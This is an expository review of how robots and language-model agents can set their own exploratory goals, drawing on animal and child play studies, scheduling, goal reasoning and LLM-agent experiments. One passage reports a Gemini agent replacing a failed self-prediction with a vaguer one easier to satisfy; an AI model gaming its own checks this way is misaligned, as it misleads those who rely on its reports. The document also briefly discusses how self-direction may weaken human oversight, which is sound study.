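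Experiments with rats show a similar pattern. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment, which they attribute to Karn and Munn, where rats benefited most if their unrewarded runs ended at the future food location. Rats that explored for the same length of time but left from anywhere benefited less, though they still did better than rats that had not explored. Croake attributes what appears to be the same experiment to Karn and Porter, and reports that the differences were not significant.

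Sutherland and Linggard studied rats swimming in a pool with an invisible platform. Rats that had practised with the platform in its later position found it fastest. Rats that had practised with it in the wrong position were at first slower than rats that knew only a different pool, but soon became faster than them. The platform was probably a reward, because it let the rats stop swimming, so the study is better evidence about where to practise than about learning without reward. For the tabletop robot, it suggests that an hour of putting balls in the drawer could briefly slow the robot down if the owner then wants everything in the cup.

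A larger problem with applying these results to the opportunity robot is that nobody established that the exploring rats had goals. They may simply have wandered about, and where a run had a fixed end point, the experimenter chose it. Latent learning therefore supports giving a robot time to explore, but not necessarily giving it goals, since a robot that moved at random for an hour would also be exploring.

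### Children who take the long way round

Children's goals are easier to identify than animals' goals. Chu and Schulz (2023) noted in *Not Playing by the Rules* that children at play often make things harder for themselves, for example by crossing a room without touching the floor. To find out whether this is typical of play, they ran a series of experiments with visitors to a children's museum.

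In the first experiment, 24 children aged three to six judged which of two characters was playing in each of three stories. In one story, one character picked up sticks from the ground while the other jumped for sticks on a tree. Fourteen children chose the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine did so in two. This result is only suggestive, because the inefficient actions were also more eye-catching and the children had to pick one of the two.

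In the second experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds did the fetching themselves. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. In another room, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. Each child did one task as a favour, after the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers. For the other task, she said she had paperwork to do and suggested that the child play a game of getting the pencils or stickers. Chu and Schulz counted a child as making extra effort if the child took a pencil from the wall or did anything other than walk or run straight to the stickers.

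The children might have been efficient in the favour condition only because somebody was waiting. A third experiment therefore gave children a reason of their own to find something, such as a ball to roll down a toy ramp. The ball could be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in any of twelve drawers on the other. Starting with the single drawer makes sense, because the child either finds the ball at once or learns that it must be among the twelve. A second version used a toy with two buttons and a toy with eight, and the child looked for a button that played music. After the practical task, each child played hide-and-seek with the other set of materials and chose where to play.

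| Task | Age | Costly choice for a practical purpose | Costly choice in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching pencils | 4–5 | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Fetching stickers | 4–5 | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Searching, first study | 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, replication | 4–5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, replication | 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

The difference for pencils is not statistically significant on its own, but the combined result of the fetching experiment is, and so are both results for searching at ages four and five. Those children mostly understood their choice, since about three quarters of them correctly said which search would be easier if they really wanted to find the target, as did most of those who had just chosen the harder one. The three-year-olds' choices are difficult to interpret because only 12 of the 29 could identify the easier search.

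Once the children had made a task harder, they did it efficiently. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall while playing reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who took a roundabout way to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. One child went around five times, picking up the stickers and putting them back before another lap. Chu and Schulz call this conditionally rational, because it is efficient given the costs and rewards the child made up.

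The spiral was an opportunity because it made a new goal possible. Most of the playing children adopted that goal or an equally unnecessary one, while all 19 children who fetched the stickers as a favour ignored the spiral. Chu and Schulz think the opportunities in the room shaped what the children specifically did more than the instruction to play did. They concede that the instruction could still matter, since the children may have been doing what they thought "play a game" meant.

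This resembles the opportunity robot, but it isn't evidence that children have Sloman's minimal design. Chu and Schulz believe that people find it intrinsically rewarding to change what counts as a cost or a reward. Gershman also discusses the pencil experiment, and his proposal to score goals by expected prediction error (true value minus current estimate) could explain the jumping. If we ignore discounting, getting a pencil from the cup scores 1 − 1 = 0 for a child who is certain of success. If the child expects a jump to succeed 4 times in 10 and it really succeeds 7 times in 10, jumping scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it is the better goal. The experiment doesn't show whether children jump because of such a score or because the pencil is there.

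### Foolish goals and the search for information

Many researchers see exploratory play as a search for information, and they have good evidence. Chu and Schulz describe an experiment in which eleven-month-olds saw an object apparently pass through a solid wall or float in the air. The infants tended to bang the object in the first case and drop it in the second, as if testing the property that had surprised them. In a related study, infants did not explore this way after seeing an explanation, such as a hole in the wall. Four- to eight-year-olds shake a box of marbles for longer when it is harder to tell from the sound what is inside.

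The spiral is hard to explain on this view. The stickers were at its centre whichever way the child walked, and a five-year-old presumably has little to learn about walking along a line. Hide-and-seek fits the view better. If the experimenter hides the ball on whichever side the child chooses, as her wording suggests, a single drawer leaves no uncertainty about where the ball is, while twelve equally likely drawers leave log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. A child looking for information should therefore choose the twelve drawers too.

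*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) defends goals like the spiral, arguing that even a foolish or unreachable goal has structure that helps with thinking and planning. A planner faces an endless number of possible plans, most of them useless. A goal narrows the search, whether or not it is worth reaching, because it provides a test that a plan has to pass.

Suppose the tabletop robot adopts the goal of putting the ball on a lamp well out of reach. Its planner has to look for ways to gain height, such as standing the cup on the chest and the ball on the cup. The ball never gets to the lamp, but the robot has worked out a way to raise things, which may be useful when the owner wants something put on a shelf. A robot looking only for information might never have considered stacking them, because it already knew how far its arm could reach and how cups behave.

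In 2023, Chu and Schulz made the related suggestion that the reward of play may be tied to thinking rather than to learning. Inventing a problem can produce ideas that nobody was looking for. Someone who explores only where they expect to gain information will miss whatever they had no reason to expect, so other ways of exploring may be worth trying. They describe these ideas as speculative.

Some evidence suggests that people treat goals as more than a means to a reward. In experiments for Chu's dissertation *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (2023), adults and children stuck with a goal they had chosen even when an easier one was available. They also endorsed implausible conjectures, judging them mainly by how well they would answer the question. Chu concludes that people use goals as valuable constraints on reasoning. But neither result shows that people have better ideas when pursuing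 a foolish goal than when pursuing a sensible one. The same persistence would also keep the robot working on the lamp long after it had run out of new plans.

The view that play reduces uncertainty about the world makes testable predictions and fits the infants well, but it doesn't seem to cover everything children do. Its supporters could reply that a new plan is also a kind of information. But if any new idea counts, the view is consistent with whatever a child does, much like the formula that gives the robot a point for doing what it was going to do anyway. Chu and Schulz suggest that gaining information is one function of play among others.

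### Whether play makes children more competent

Chu and Schulz recorded which goals the children pursued but did not test what they learned. The child who went around the spiral five times may have learned nothing that the others didn't. Choosing a goal that takes extra effort could even reduce learning, if the child would have learned more by doing something else in those few minutes.

Research on the long-term effects of play has not filled this gap. Lillard and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies of pretend play to assess whether it is crucial to development, is one of several routes to the same abilities, or merely accompanies other causes. They concluded that the evidence did not support strong claims that pretend play has a unique causal role. For example, children who pretend a lot may also have more attentive parents, so a correlation between pretending and later ability can't separate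 the effects of pretending from those of parenting. Ten years later, Chu and Schulz still described the function of play as elusive.

Pretend play also covers much more than the pursuit of unrewarded goals. For a closer test, researchers would give some children such goals, let others handle the same objects for the same time without a goal, and then set both groups a new task. This is easier with robots, because a designer can start with two identical copies, give one goals and the other random movements, and compare them afterwards.

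## Deciding when the agent is free to set its own goals

The tabletop robot's owner has gone out for an hour and left it nothing to do. The robot can use the hour to practise only if its designer has turned "no important task is pending" into a condition that a program can check. If the condition is too strict, the robot never practises, and if it is too loose, the robot may be busy with the drawer when the owner needs it.

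### A condition the robot can check

STRANDS, a European research project, ran mobile robots in offices and a care home for weeks at a time. STRANDS's *Routine Behaviours* describes a simple test for idleness. Once the robot has been inactive for a set time and has enough battery charge, the software calls a function named on_idle(). The designer decides what this function does, and in one version the robot drives to a random place on its map. *Idle*, a manual page for the NUClear software framework, instead describes an idle task that runs when no higher-priority work is waiting and yields when new work arrives.

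Neither test quite matches "no important task is pending". A robot may be inactive at 13:58 because its next job starts at 14:00. Another robot may have "put away the shopping" in its queue all day because nobody has been to the shop yet. For the tabletop robot, a designer could require three things:

- No assigned task is ready to start.
- t + d + m ≤ s, where t is the time now, d is the longest the practice run can take, m is the time needed to put everything back, and s is the start of the next scheduled task.
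- The battery will still hold enough charge for that task afterwards.

If a run takes up to six minutes, tidying takes two and the next task starts at 14:00, the robot may begin at 13:50 but not at 13:55. To check this, a scheduler needs detailed information about each task. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes tasks that each have a location, a maximum duration and a time window. Charging is also a task, so the scheduler can plan around it.

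These rules treat every assigned task as equally important, though. They would stop the robot from practising whenever it had buttons it could sort, even if nobody needed them until next month.

### Importance, urgency and insistence

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, consider an agent that has several independent sources of goals and too few resources to think about all of them. A goal's *importance* is how much it matters, either in itself or as a means to something else. Its *urgency* can take two forms. *Terminal urgency* is the time left before it is too late. At 4:45, for example, the goal of catching a 5:00 train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. *Gradual urgency* is how much is lost for a given delay, as when a student loses five points for each day a paper is late.

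Assessing all this takes time, so the agent needs a faster way to decide which goals to consider at all. Beaudoin and Sloman use *insistence*, a rule-of-thumb measure of a goal's importance and urgency. A filter blocks goals whose insistence is below a threshold, and the threshold rises when the agent is doing something urgent and important. Because the filter has to be fast, it can block a goal that deserves attention or let through one that the agent has already considered and rejected.

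Their example is a nursery of robot babies, which can fall into ditches, run out of charge or start hitting each other when an area gets crowded. Simple robot nannies watch the babies and send signals to the nursemaid, a more intelligent machine outside that sends back instructions. Each signal has an intensity, which is the basis for its insistence. In one scenario, the nursemaid infers at time 12 that an area is overcrowded (intensity 3), and at time 14 a nanny reports a baby with a low battery (intensity 4). The nursemaid deals with the crowding and starts on the battery. At time 16 it infers that another baby is missing (intensity 5), which interrupts its planning. It asks every nanny for a view of its area, returns to the battery problem while it waits, and then sends a nanny to the one section it hasn't checked. Meanwhile, it ignores a second baby whose charge is also low.

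The nursemaid has no spare time in this scenario, but a nanny with nothing else to do wanders around its area looking for problems. A designer could add exploratory goals at this point. The goal "ball in the drawer" has no deadline and no importance for any assigned task, so its insistence might be 1. If the threshold is 4 while the robot lays the table, the open drawer doesn't distract it. When the robot finishes and the threshold falls to 0, the drawer goal passes it. The threshold should stay low during practice, because practice doesn't need protection from interruptions.

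This makes being free a matter of degree, which seems better than waiting until the agent has no goals left in its queue. But Beaudoin and Sloman had no results to report, because Beaudoin was still implementing their proposed design. In *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, Norman (1997) developed a related mechanism that limits how many goals compete for planning at once. Norman also points out that an agent may generate a goal long before it has to act on it. A robot that has to lay the table at seven can therefore still be free to set its own goals at three.

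### Keeping a list of pending goals

An agent also needs to store goals it isn't pursuing yet. This is one subject of goal reasoning, the study of agents that deliberate about their objectives and can change them. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) recommends such agents when the human operator isn't always available and nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance. An underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact for weeks.

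In an early model, goal-driven autonomy, the agent compares what happened with what its plan predicted. If they differ, it looks for an explanation and formulates a new goal. A goal manager then updates the set of pending goals and passes one to the planner. Aha's group later developed the Goal Lifecycle, which stores each goal with constraints on pursuing it.

In this cycle, the robot could *formulate* the drawer goal with the constraint that no assigned task is ready, and *select* it once the constraint holds and the gripper is free. It would then *expand* the goal into several possible plans, *commit* to one and *dispatch* it for execution. If the owner comes back and asks for a spoon while the ball is in the gripper, the robot evaluates the goal again and can continue, repair the plan, defer the goal or drop it. Here it should defer the goal by putting the ball down and returning the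 goal to an earlier stage. After fetching the spoon, it should check the constraints again, because the owner may have shut the drawer.

### Three ways to use spare time

Some robots fill gaps in their schedule with exploration. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) calls the choice between multiple goals a key issue in integrating exploration. Korein, Coltin and Veloso (2014) use a strict order of priority in *Constrained Scheduling of Robot Exploration Tasks*. Their simulated office robot delivered messages, and a delivery failed if the recipient's door was closed. The robot first scheduled its deliveries for the times when they were most likely to succeed, and then as early as possible within those times. It then filled the gaps with trips along hallways to see which doors were open, so exploration never led it to schedule a delivery for a later or less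 promising time.

The robot ranked hallways by the value of the observations divided by the time they would take. In the more successful version, the value of observing a door was 1/(1 + n)², where n is the number of earlier observations of that door, with those made at other times counting less. The first observation is worth 1, a second at the same time ¼, and a third ⅑. The building had 203 doors, and the robot received four requests in each of 100 half-hour intervals. By the end it achieved about 97% of the best possible success rate, more than robots that explored at random or not at all.

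So spare time can improve a robot's work without delaying it, at least in simulation. But this robot knew all four requests at the start of each half-hour, and it explored to learn about the doors its deliveries depended on. Its goals were not exploratory in the strict sense, because reaching them had expected value for its assigned tasks.

Real robots also have gaps between tasks. In the two STRANDS deployments of 2015, the robots performed tasks for only slightly more than half of their permitted operating time, although charging and breakdowns took up some of the rest. A robot could also use a gap to prepare for its next task. *Right Place, Right Time* (Street, Lacerda and colleagues, 2024) studies how to allocate tasks among several robots when the times and places of new tasks are uncertain.

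A language model can prepare without moving anything. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, divide a problem into a context c, such as a set of documents, and a question q that arrives later. A model normally does all its reasoning after the question arrives, with some budget of computation B. With sleep-time compute, it first adds inferences to the context while it is idle, and then answers with a much smaller budget b:

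S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

Here S is the idle reasoning, c′ is the expanded context, T_b is the reasoning after the question arrives, and a is the answer. On mathematics problems split this way, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More idle computation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level problems and up to 18% on competition problems. When ten questions shared a context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computation while the user waits costs ten times as much as idle computation.

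The benefit was greatest when the question was easy to predict from the context. Preparation could make the results slightly worse when the model had a large budget after the question arrived. Lin and colleagues suggest the extra notes may have been distracting. They found the same pattern when a coding agent had to edit the right files in a large codebase. They used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact numbers may differ for current ones. Sleep-time compute therefore helps least when nobody can predict what comes next, which is the situation exploratory goals are meant for.

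The third approach is to let the agent play before it has any work. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left language-model agents on a simulated island for thirty hours, and in *Is this machine playing?* they suggest a play phase like this, which they compare to childhood. No task can arrive during the play phase, so the designer doesn't need to detect idleness or handle interruptions. But the agent may practise somewhere that differs from where it will work. The tabletop robot, for example, can only find out at home that its owner's drawer sticks. A long play phase in simulation followed by short practice runs at home might be a sensible compromise.

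### When a task arrives during practice

Suppose that tasks arrive at random, on average twice an hour. The chance that at least one arrives during a practice run of L hours is

P = 1 − e^(−2L)

For a six-minute run, L is 0.1 and P is about 18%. If nothing can interrupt the run, the new task waits about three minutes on average and six at most. If the robot can stop every 30 seconds, there is about a 1.7% chance (1 − e^(−1/60)) that a task arrives during any one 30-second stretch, and it then waits about 15 seconds on average for the stretch to end.

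Stopping points don't make interruptions any rarer. The chance that a task arrives is 1.7% in each 30-second stretch, but still 18% over the twelve stretches of a six-minute run. A robot that practises in all its spare time will make nearly every new task wait a little, however short the stretches are. The designer should therefore mainly limit how long a task can wait, including the time the robot needs to stop safely. A robot holding a cup in the air, for example, has to put it down first.

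STRANDS handles this by making tasks interruptible by default, so an urgent request stops whatever the robot is doing. A designer can mark a task as uninterruptible, and the software checks this setting just before interrupting. The setting can change during the task, so the tabletop robot could block interruptions only while holding the cup.

It is less clear that the robot should wait for a period of inactivity before it starts. If tasks arrive completely at random, a new task is as likely to arrive in the next minute after ten quiet minutes as after one. Waiting helps only if tasks come in bursts, for example if an owner who asks for a spoon usually wants a bowl as well.

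### Limits on free practice

Even if practice never delays a task directly, it can interfere with work by draining the battery or leaving the ball where the owner can't find it. If the agent adds up the values of work and practice, enough small experiments could outweigh a delivery. Korein and colleagues' strict priorities prevent this, but under them a robot with no gaps in its schedule would never learn anything new. A designer could instead reserve a short slot for practice, much as the STRANDS robots schedule charging and database backups. STRANDS's *Spatio-temporal topological exploration* gives exploration tasks a set duration in seconds.

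Exploratory goals are also hard to drop. They have no deadline, and nobody complains if the robot fails. Beaudoin and Sloman want an agent to keep track of which actions serve which goal, so that it can delete them together when the goal becomes pointless. They describe an earlier system, by Firby, in which a process ended only if it had reached its goal, had tried every solution, or no longer met its conditions. Under these rules, a robot trying to put a ball on a lamp out of reach could go on for hours, because there is always another way to stack things. It also needs a limit on time or attempts, and it should remember that it gave up, or it will adopt the same goal the next time it sees the lamp.

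Moving around also carries risks. In their two 2015 deployments, the STRANDS robots travelled about 68 kilometres. They made 1,700 attempts to recover from navigation failures, 993 of them unsuccessful, and another 325 after something had pressed the bumper. A pressed bumper cuts off the motors, so the robot has to ask someone to push it free. These problems arose during ordinary operation, and a robot that also drives around between tasks would probably need rescuing more often. Hawes and colleagues restrict their robots to known routes and mark some areas as no-go zones. Tasks that run overnight, after the day's routine, may not involve any movement.

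*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a household robot system with similar limits. Before any physical action, the software checks that the robot is authorised and ready. Each robot can run only one activity involving motion at a time, and a person can stop one robot without affecting the others. The authorisation check is hard to apply to exploratory goals because nobody has asked for them. An owner could give standing permission for certain objects and hours, but would have to identify in advance any objects the robot shouldn't handle, such as the good glasses.

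Even when a robot has permission to set its own goals, being good at it may make the robot worse at following instructions. Cloos and colleagues warn of this conflict and add that self-direction could weaken human oversight. They think an agent should explore freely where the setting is appropriate and follow instructions strictly everywhere else, such as when driving a car on the road or working in a factory. For free exploration, they recommend purpose-built settings with extra monitoring and containment, such as a sandboxed simulation that records everything. A table with a ball and a wooden chest might be a reasonable physical equivalent, provided that the robot can't reach hazards such as a stove.

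## Detecting opportunities and stating them as goals

The tabletop robot is free to practise and is allowed to handle the ball, the cup and the chest, but it still needs something to try. Some component has to turn what the robot perceives and knows into a goal with a test. Sloman's copying mechanism does this by editing descriptions of events the robot has seen. Other designs start from a surprise, a condition in the surroundings, a rule of thumb, a range of measurable outcomes or a language model's suggestions. The designs fail in different ways, so the choice among them matters.

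### Goals from surprises

An agent can acquire goals through goal-driven autonomy, in which it sets a new goal when its plan's predictions fail. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011) describe this process in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*. The planner returns each action with an expectation about the state that should follow. When the observed state differs, the agent forms a hypothesis about the cause of the discrepancy. It then uses the discrepancy, the hypothesis and the current state to generate a new goal, which it adds to its pending goals.

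In one example, a ship is carrying cargo when signs of a storm appear, and the new goal is to get the ship to shelter. In a tabletop example, a robot follows a plan that should put a ball in a drawer, but the camera shows the ball behind a cup. The gripper may have opened too early, so the new goal might be to drop the ball from a point two centimetres further in.

Most of the difficulty lies in generating the goal. An earlier agent, ARTUE, used expert-written rules and could not respond to situations they didn't cover. Powell and colleagues built a version that asks an expert for a goal and stores the answer with a description of the situation. Each description contains 40 to 70 facts, but usually only one to five matter, so the agent might link "seek shelter" to a helicopter's position as well as to the storm until the expert corrects it.

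They tested this agent in two simulated naval scenarios, with a program standing in for the expert. The agent maintained 90% of the best possible performance after 5 training trials in the first scenario and 15 in the second. Over all of its training, it asked about 27 questions in the first and about 11 in the second. Without criticism of its mistakes, the agent could fail catastrophically.

The robot has no expert to ask during the free hour, and it needs a plan before any result can contradict that plan. A robot standing still might predict that nothing on the table will move, and it would usually be right. Surprise therefore seems a poor source for the robot's first goal, though a good one for its second.

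### Goals from conditions in the surroundings

Grosinger, Pecora and Saffiotti, in *Find Out Why Reading This Paper is an Opportunity of Type Opp0*, ask when a household robot should act without being told to. In their example, a banana turns from fresh to ripe, overripe and rotten while the person in the house has breakfast, reads, has lunch or goes out. The robot can bring the person the banana or throw it away. Undesirable outcomes include the banana rotting and the robot force-feeding someone who is asleep.

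The method needs four inputs: the current state s, a division of all states into desirable and undesirable ones, a list of things the robot can do, and a model of how the world changes if the robot does nothing. The model gives Fᵏ(s), the set of states the world could be in after k steps without the robot's help. An action is *beneficial* in a state if the robot can carry it out there and every possible result is desirable. Grosinger and colleagues then define several types of opportunity. Two of them are:

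- Opp₀: s is undesirable, and the action is beneficial now.
- Opp₅: some state in Fᵏ(s) is undesirable, and if the robot acts now, every state it could be in k steps after that is desirable.

The algorithm checks every type of opportunity against every action, looking further and further ahead up to a limit. It outputs a list of actions the robot could take, each with the state in which to start it.

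They tested this on a real mobile robot with an arm, with the algorithm looking one step ahead. A pill box stood in for the banana because it was easier to grasp. The algorithm found no opportunity when the user was having breakfast and the banana was fresh, or when the user was reading and the banana was ripe. Once the banana was overripe, it would be rotten one step later, so bringing it became an Opp₅ and the robot delivered the box.

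This is a demonstration that the definitions can run a robot, with one object and one user. The researchers had also hard-coded how the banana and the user would change over time. A bigger problem for exploratory goals is that these opportunities are all meant to remove or prevent something undesirable. A ball lying next to an open drawer is perfectly acceptable, so the method gives the robot no reason to put it in. (Read literally, one of the other definitions, Opp₄, holds for *every* action when nothing undesirable is coming, because it only says what must be true of undesirable states. That is presumably not intended.)

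A designer could keep the part that matches actions to situations and drop the requirement about desirability. The robot would have rules such as:

if a container is open, an object is within reach, and the object is narrower than the opening, then propose "object in container"

The ball is 4 centimetres across and the drawer is open 6 centimetres, so the rule proposes "ball in the drawer". It wouldn't propose "cup in the drawer" for a cup 8 centimetres wide. The goals it proposes are usually achievable, because the rule has already checked for the main obstacles.

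Goals generated by rules can be very repetitive. A rule about ordered pairs of objects can produce up to n(n − 1) goals, which is 6 for three objects and 380 for twenty, and most of the 380 would be much the same exercise. The robot will also never propose a kind of goal that its designer didn't think of, such as stacking objects when no rule covers stacking.

### Goals from rules of thumb

A program can get further with rules that operate on its own results. AM, a program described by Lenat (1976), proposed its own research tasks in elementary mathematics. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality. Each concept had about 25 slots for things like definitions, examples and generalisations, and most were empty. AM also had about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb.

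AM kept an agenda of tasks, each with reasons for doing it. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons, such as "find examples of equal sets", and ran the heuristics that applied. For this task, they filled in the examples slot of the concept "equal sets". Some heuristics also added new tasks to the agenda or created new concepts with empty slots of their own.

By one heuristic, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test may be more interesting. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few, so it weakened "equal" to "has the same length", a first step toward the idea of a number. Another heuristic is to look at the things that a function sends to an extreme value. Applied to the function that counts a number's divisors, it picks out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which are the primes.

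The first of these rules would also work on the table. If the robot misses the drawer 20 times and gets the ball in twice, it could weaken "ball in the drawer" to "ball touches the chest" and practise that.

AM reached the concepts of natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. Lenat states that it found no mathematics on its own that was new to humanity. In one experiment, he added concepts from plane geometry, and the program was almost as productive in geometry as in its original field.

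Later assessments were less favourable. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded that AM was apparently limited in the end by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Its rules were good at getting from sets to numbers, but number theory needs rules about numbers. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich said AM succeeded in producing interesting behaviour but failed methodologically, because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

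AM is therefore decent evidence that a few hundred rules can generate a long series of sensible goals that build on each other, but weak evidence about how long such a series can continue. It is also hard to know how much of the result was already implicit in the rules, since Lenat suggested collecting such rules by working backwards from known discoveries.

### Goals from a space of outcomes

A goal can also be a point in a space of measurements. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, describe a family of algorithms that work this way. An engineer gives the robot a space of possible goals and a function that scores any outcome against any goal. The robot then repeats a loop:

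1. Observe the current situation.
2. Choose a goal from the space.
3. Use past attempts to find the movement most likely to reach it, perhaps with some random variation.
4. Carry out the movement within a time limit.
5. Measure the outcome, score it, and store everything.

In a simple case, the goal g is how far and in which direction the ball should move, the outcome o is how it actually moved, and the score is

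R = e^(−‖g − o‖²)

Suppose distances are in decimetres and the robot tries to push the ball one decimetre to the right. If the ball goes one decimetre to the left instead, the score is e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. But the same push would score 1 for the goal of moving the ball one decimetre to the left, so the robot now knows how to do that.

Forestier and colleagues point out that if the robot tried movements at random instead, most might miss the ball, or might all have the same effect. Aiming at different outcomes spreads the attempts over the things that can happen to the ball, which are what the robot needs to learn about.

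The drawback is that the goal space can contain many impossible goals. In one example, a ball can move only inside a 10 × 10 square, but the robot can set a goal of moving it by (100, 100). If the robot drew goals evenly from displacements between −100 and 100 in each direction, at most 1 in 100 would be possible. The architecture tolerates this because attempting an impossible goal still produces data about possible ones.

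Some objects are also beyond the robot's control. In Forestier and colleagues' physical experiment, a humanoid arm could move two joysticks, one of which controlled a second robot that could hit a ball. The scene also included two objects that moved at random and six that never moved. The arm's software had a space of goals for each of these too, but no information about which objects the arm could affect. A robot that picks goals evenly from all the spaces will spend much of its time trying to move objects it can't affect. Forestier and colleagues deal with this by favouring goals on which the robot is improving. This helps the robot choose among goals but doesn't prevent impossible ones from arising.

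A more cautious designer could restrict the robot's goals to outcomes it has already produced and small variations on them. The robot once rolled the ball behind the cup by accident, so it could try to do that again on purpose or roll the ball slightly further. Few of these goals would be impossible, but a robot that had never moved the drawer would be slow to set opening it as a goal.

### Goals from a language model

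A language model can suggest goals that nobody wrote a rule for, because its training text describes drawers, balls and what people do with them. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose practice tasks for a simulated robot. Another part of the system then writes code to try to carry them out.

The model receives a description of the scene, a summary of the robot's skills with their success rates, and a record of the last ten attempts. Its instructions are to vary the tasks, avoid repeating the same action on the same object, change one thing at a time after a success, and simplify or change direction after a failure. It returns several candidate tasks and lists the objects and skills each would need.

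Zhang and colleagues show the fifteenth round of one run in detail. The robot could see a spray bottle, a black cloth, a tissue box, a toilet and a white cabinet. The software removed the toilet because it was out of reach. The model also received a list of 22 skills, 9 of which the robot had learned during play. Among the last ten tasks were two successful attempts to close a drawer, and failed attempts to lift a toothpaste tube and a videocassette. The model proposed five tasks:

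- Push the top drawer of the cabinet closed.
- Pull the partly open drawer out further.
- Pick up the black cloth.
- Lift the tissue box straight up.
- Put the black cloth in the open drawer.

Some of these suggestions look like responses to the record. Closing the top drawer is a small change from something that had worked, and pulling the drawer further out tries the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues caution that this is their interpretation, because the log doesn't record which part of the input led to which suggestion. The software rejected picking up the cloth because the simulation didn't support it. A scoring rule then selected the tissue box, which the robot failed to lift in four attempts.

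This comes closer than the other methods to what the opportunity robot needs, because the open drawer in the scene leads directly to goals about that drawer. The veto shows that the suggestions still need checking, since a model can easily propose a goal that sounds reasonable but that the robot or the simulator can't carry out.

A proposer can also look for gaps in what the agent has learned. If the tabletop robot sorts its skills into groups and has nine for grasping but only one for opening things, the model could suggest something else to open. This discourages repetition, but a group can be empty because the agent's surroundings give it no way to learn those skills. A robot with no liquids on its table, for example, can't learn to pour them.

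### What language models do without a task

Zhang and colleagues gave their model a scene and detailed instructions. Two studies from 2025 are informative about what models do with much less.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles, and the model's final response in one cycle became its input in the next. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns: carrying out a project, experimenting on the agent's own thinking, and philosophising about its nature.

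| Model | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 began with how ants find routes, developed an algorithm that marks bad routes with "negative pheromones", and wrote a simulation to test it. It couldn't run the simulation, so it checked the code by hand and found four bugs. In another run, Gemini wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, then replaced the prediction with a vaguer one that was easier to satisfy.

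These models set their own goals instead of sitting idle, and no one scored those goals. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text and does not claim that the agents are self-aware.

The behavior in the table partly reflects the experimental setup, so the table isn't a list of what each model "wants" to do. The prompt told the agents that they were designed for continuous exploration and had to choose what to explore. They had nothing to act on except their own notes and one person to talk to, so it isn't very surprising that they examined themselves in 11 of the 18 runs. The settings also kept randomness low, which probably made runs of the same model more alike. An agent with a drawer in front of it might have behaved quite differently, and so might a newer model.

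*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and could list, read and write files. When no user gave it a task, it had to propose one, solve it, and save whatever it chose to keep for the next run.

Left to itself, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs that recognise perfect numbers and squares. Nachkov and colleagues note that tasks like these are common in training data. The agent solved them very well, which suggests that it learned little from them.

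The agent also sometimes proposed the same task again in the next run because it hadn't recorded finishing it, or had recorded the result without the task. Storing the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most variety. The agent looked through its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. If a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted in the next run but didn't save the advice, so the improvement didn't last.

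These observations are qualitative, and a 4-billion-parameter model is far less capable than the strongest current ones. Better models would presumably keep better notes, but the tendency to suggest familiar tasks may be harder to remove. A language model's suggestions come from what people have written about, and people write about prime-number checkers more often than about this particular drawer.

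### Stating a goal so that a program can check it

Many of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' record begin with phrases like "I wonder what happens if I lift the lever". This is a fine reason to act, but it doesn't define failure, since something will happen whatever the robot does. To learn from failure, the robot needs a test of whether it reached its goal. The goal "ball in the drawer" can have three kinds of test.

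The simplest is a target state. The robot measures the ball's position from one corner of the drawer's interior, in centimetres, and the goal is a region:

0 ≤ x ≤ 20, 0 ≤ y ≤ 15, 0 ≤ z ≤ 8

The test outputs 1 if the ball's centre is inside this box. A planning program might write the same goal as a predicate, In(ball, drawer), and rely on the simulator for the measurements. Zhang and colleagues write goals as predicates where they can. For example, their goal for putting butter on a plate is (On butter_1 plate_1).

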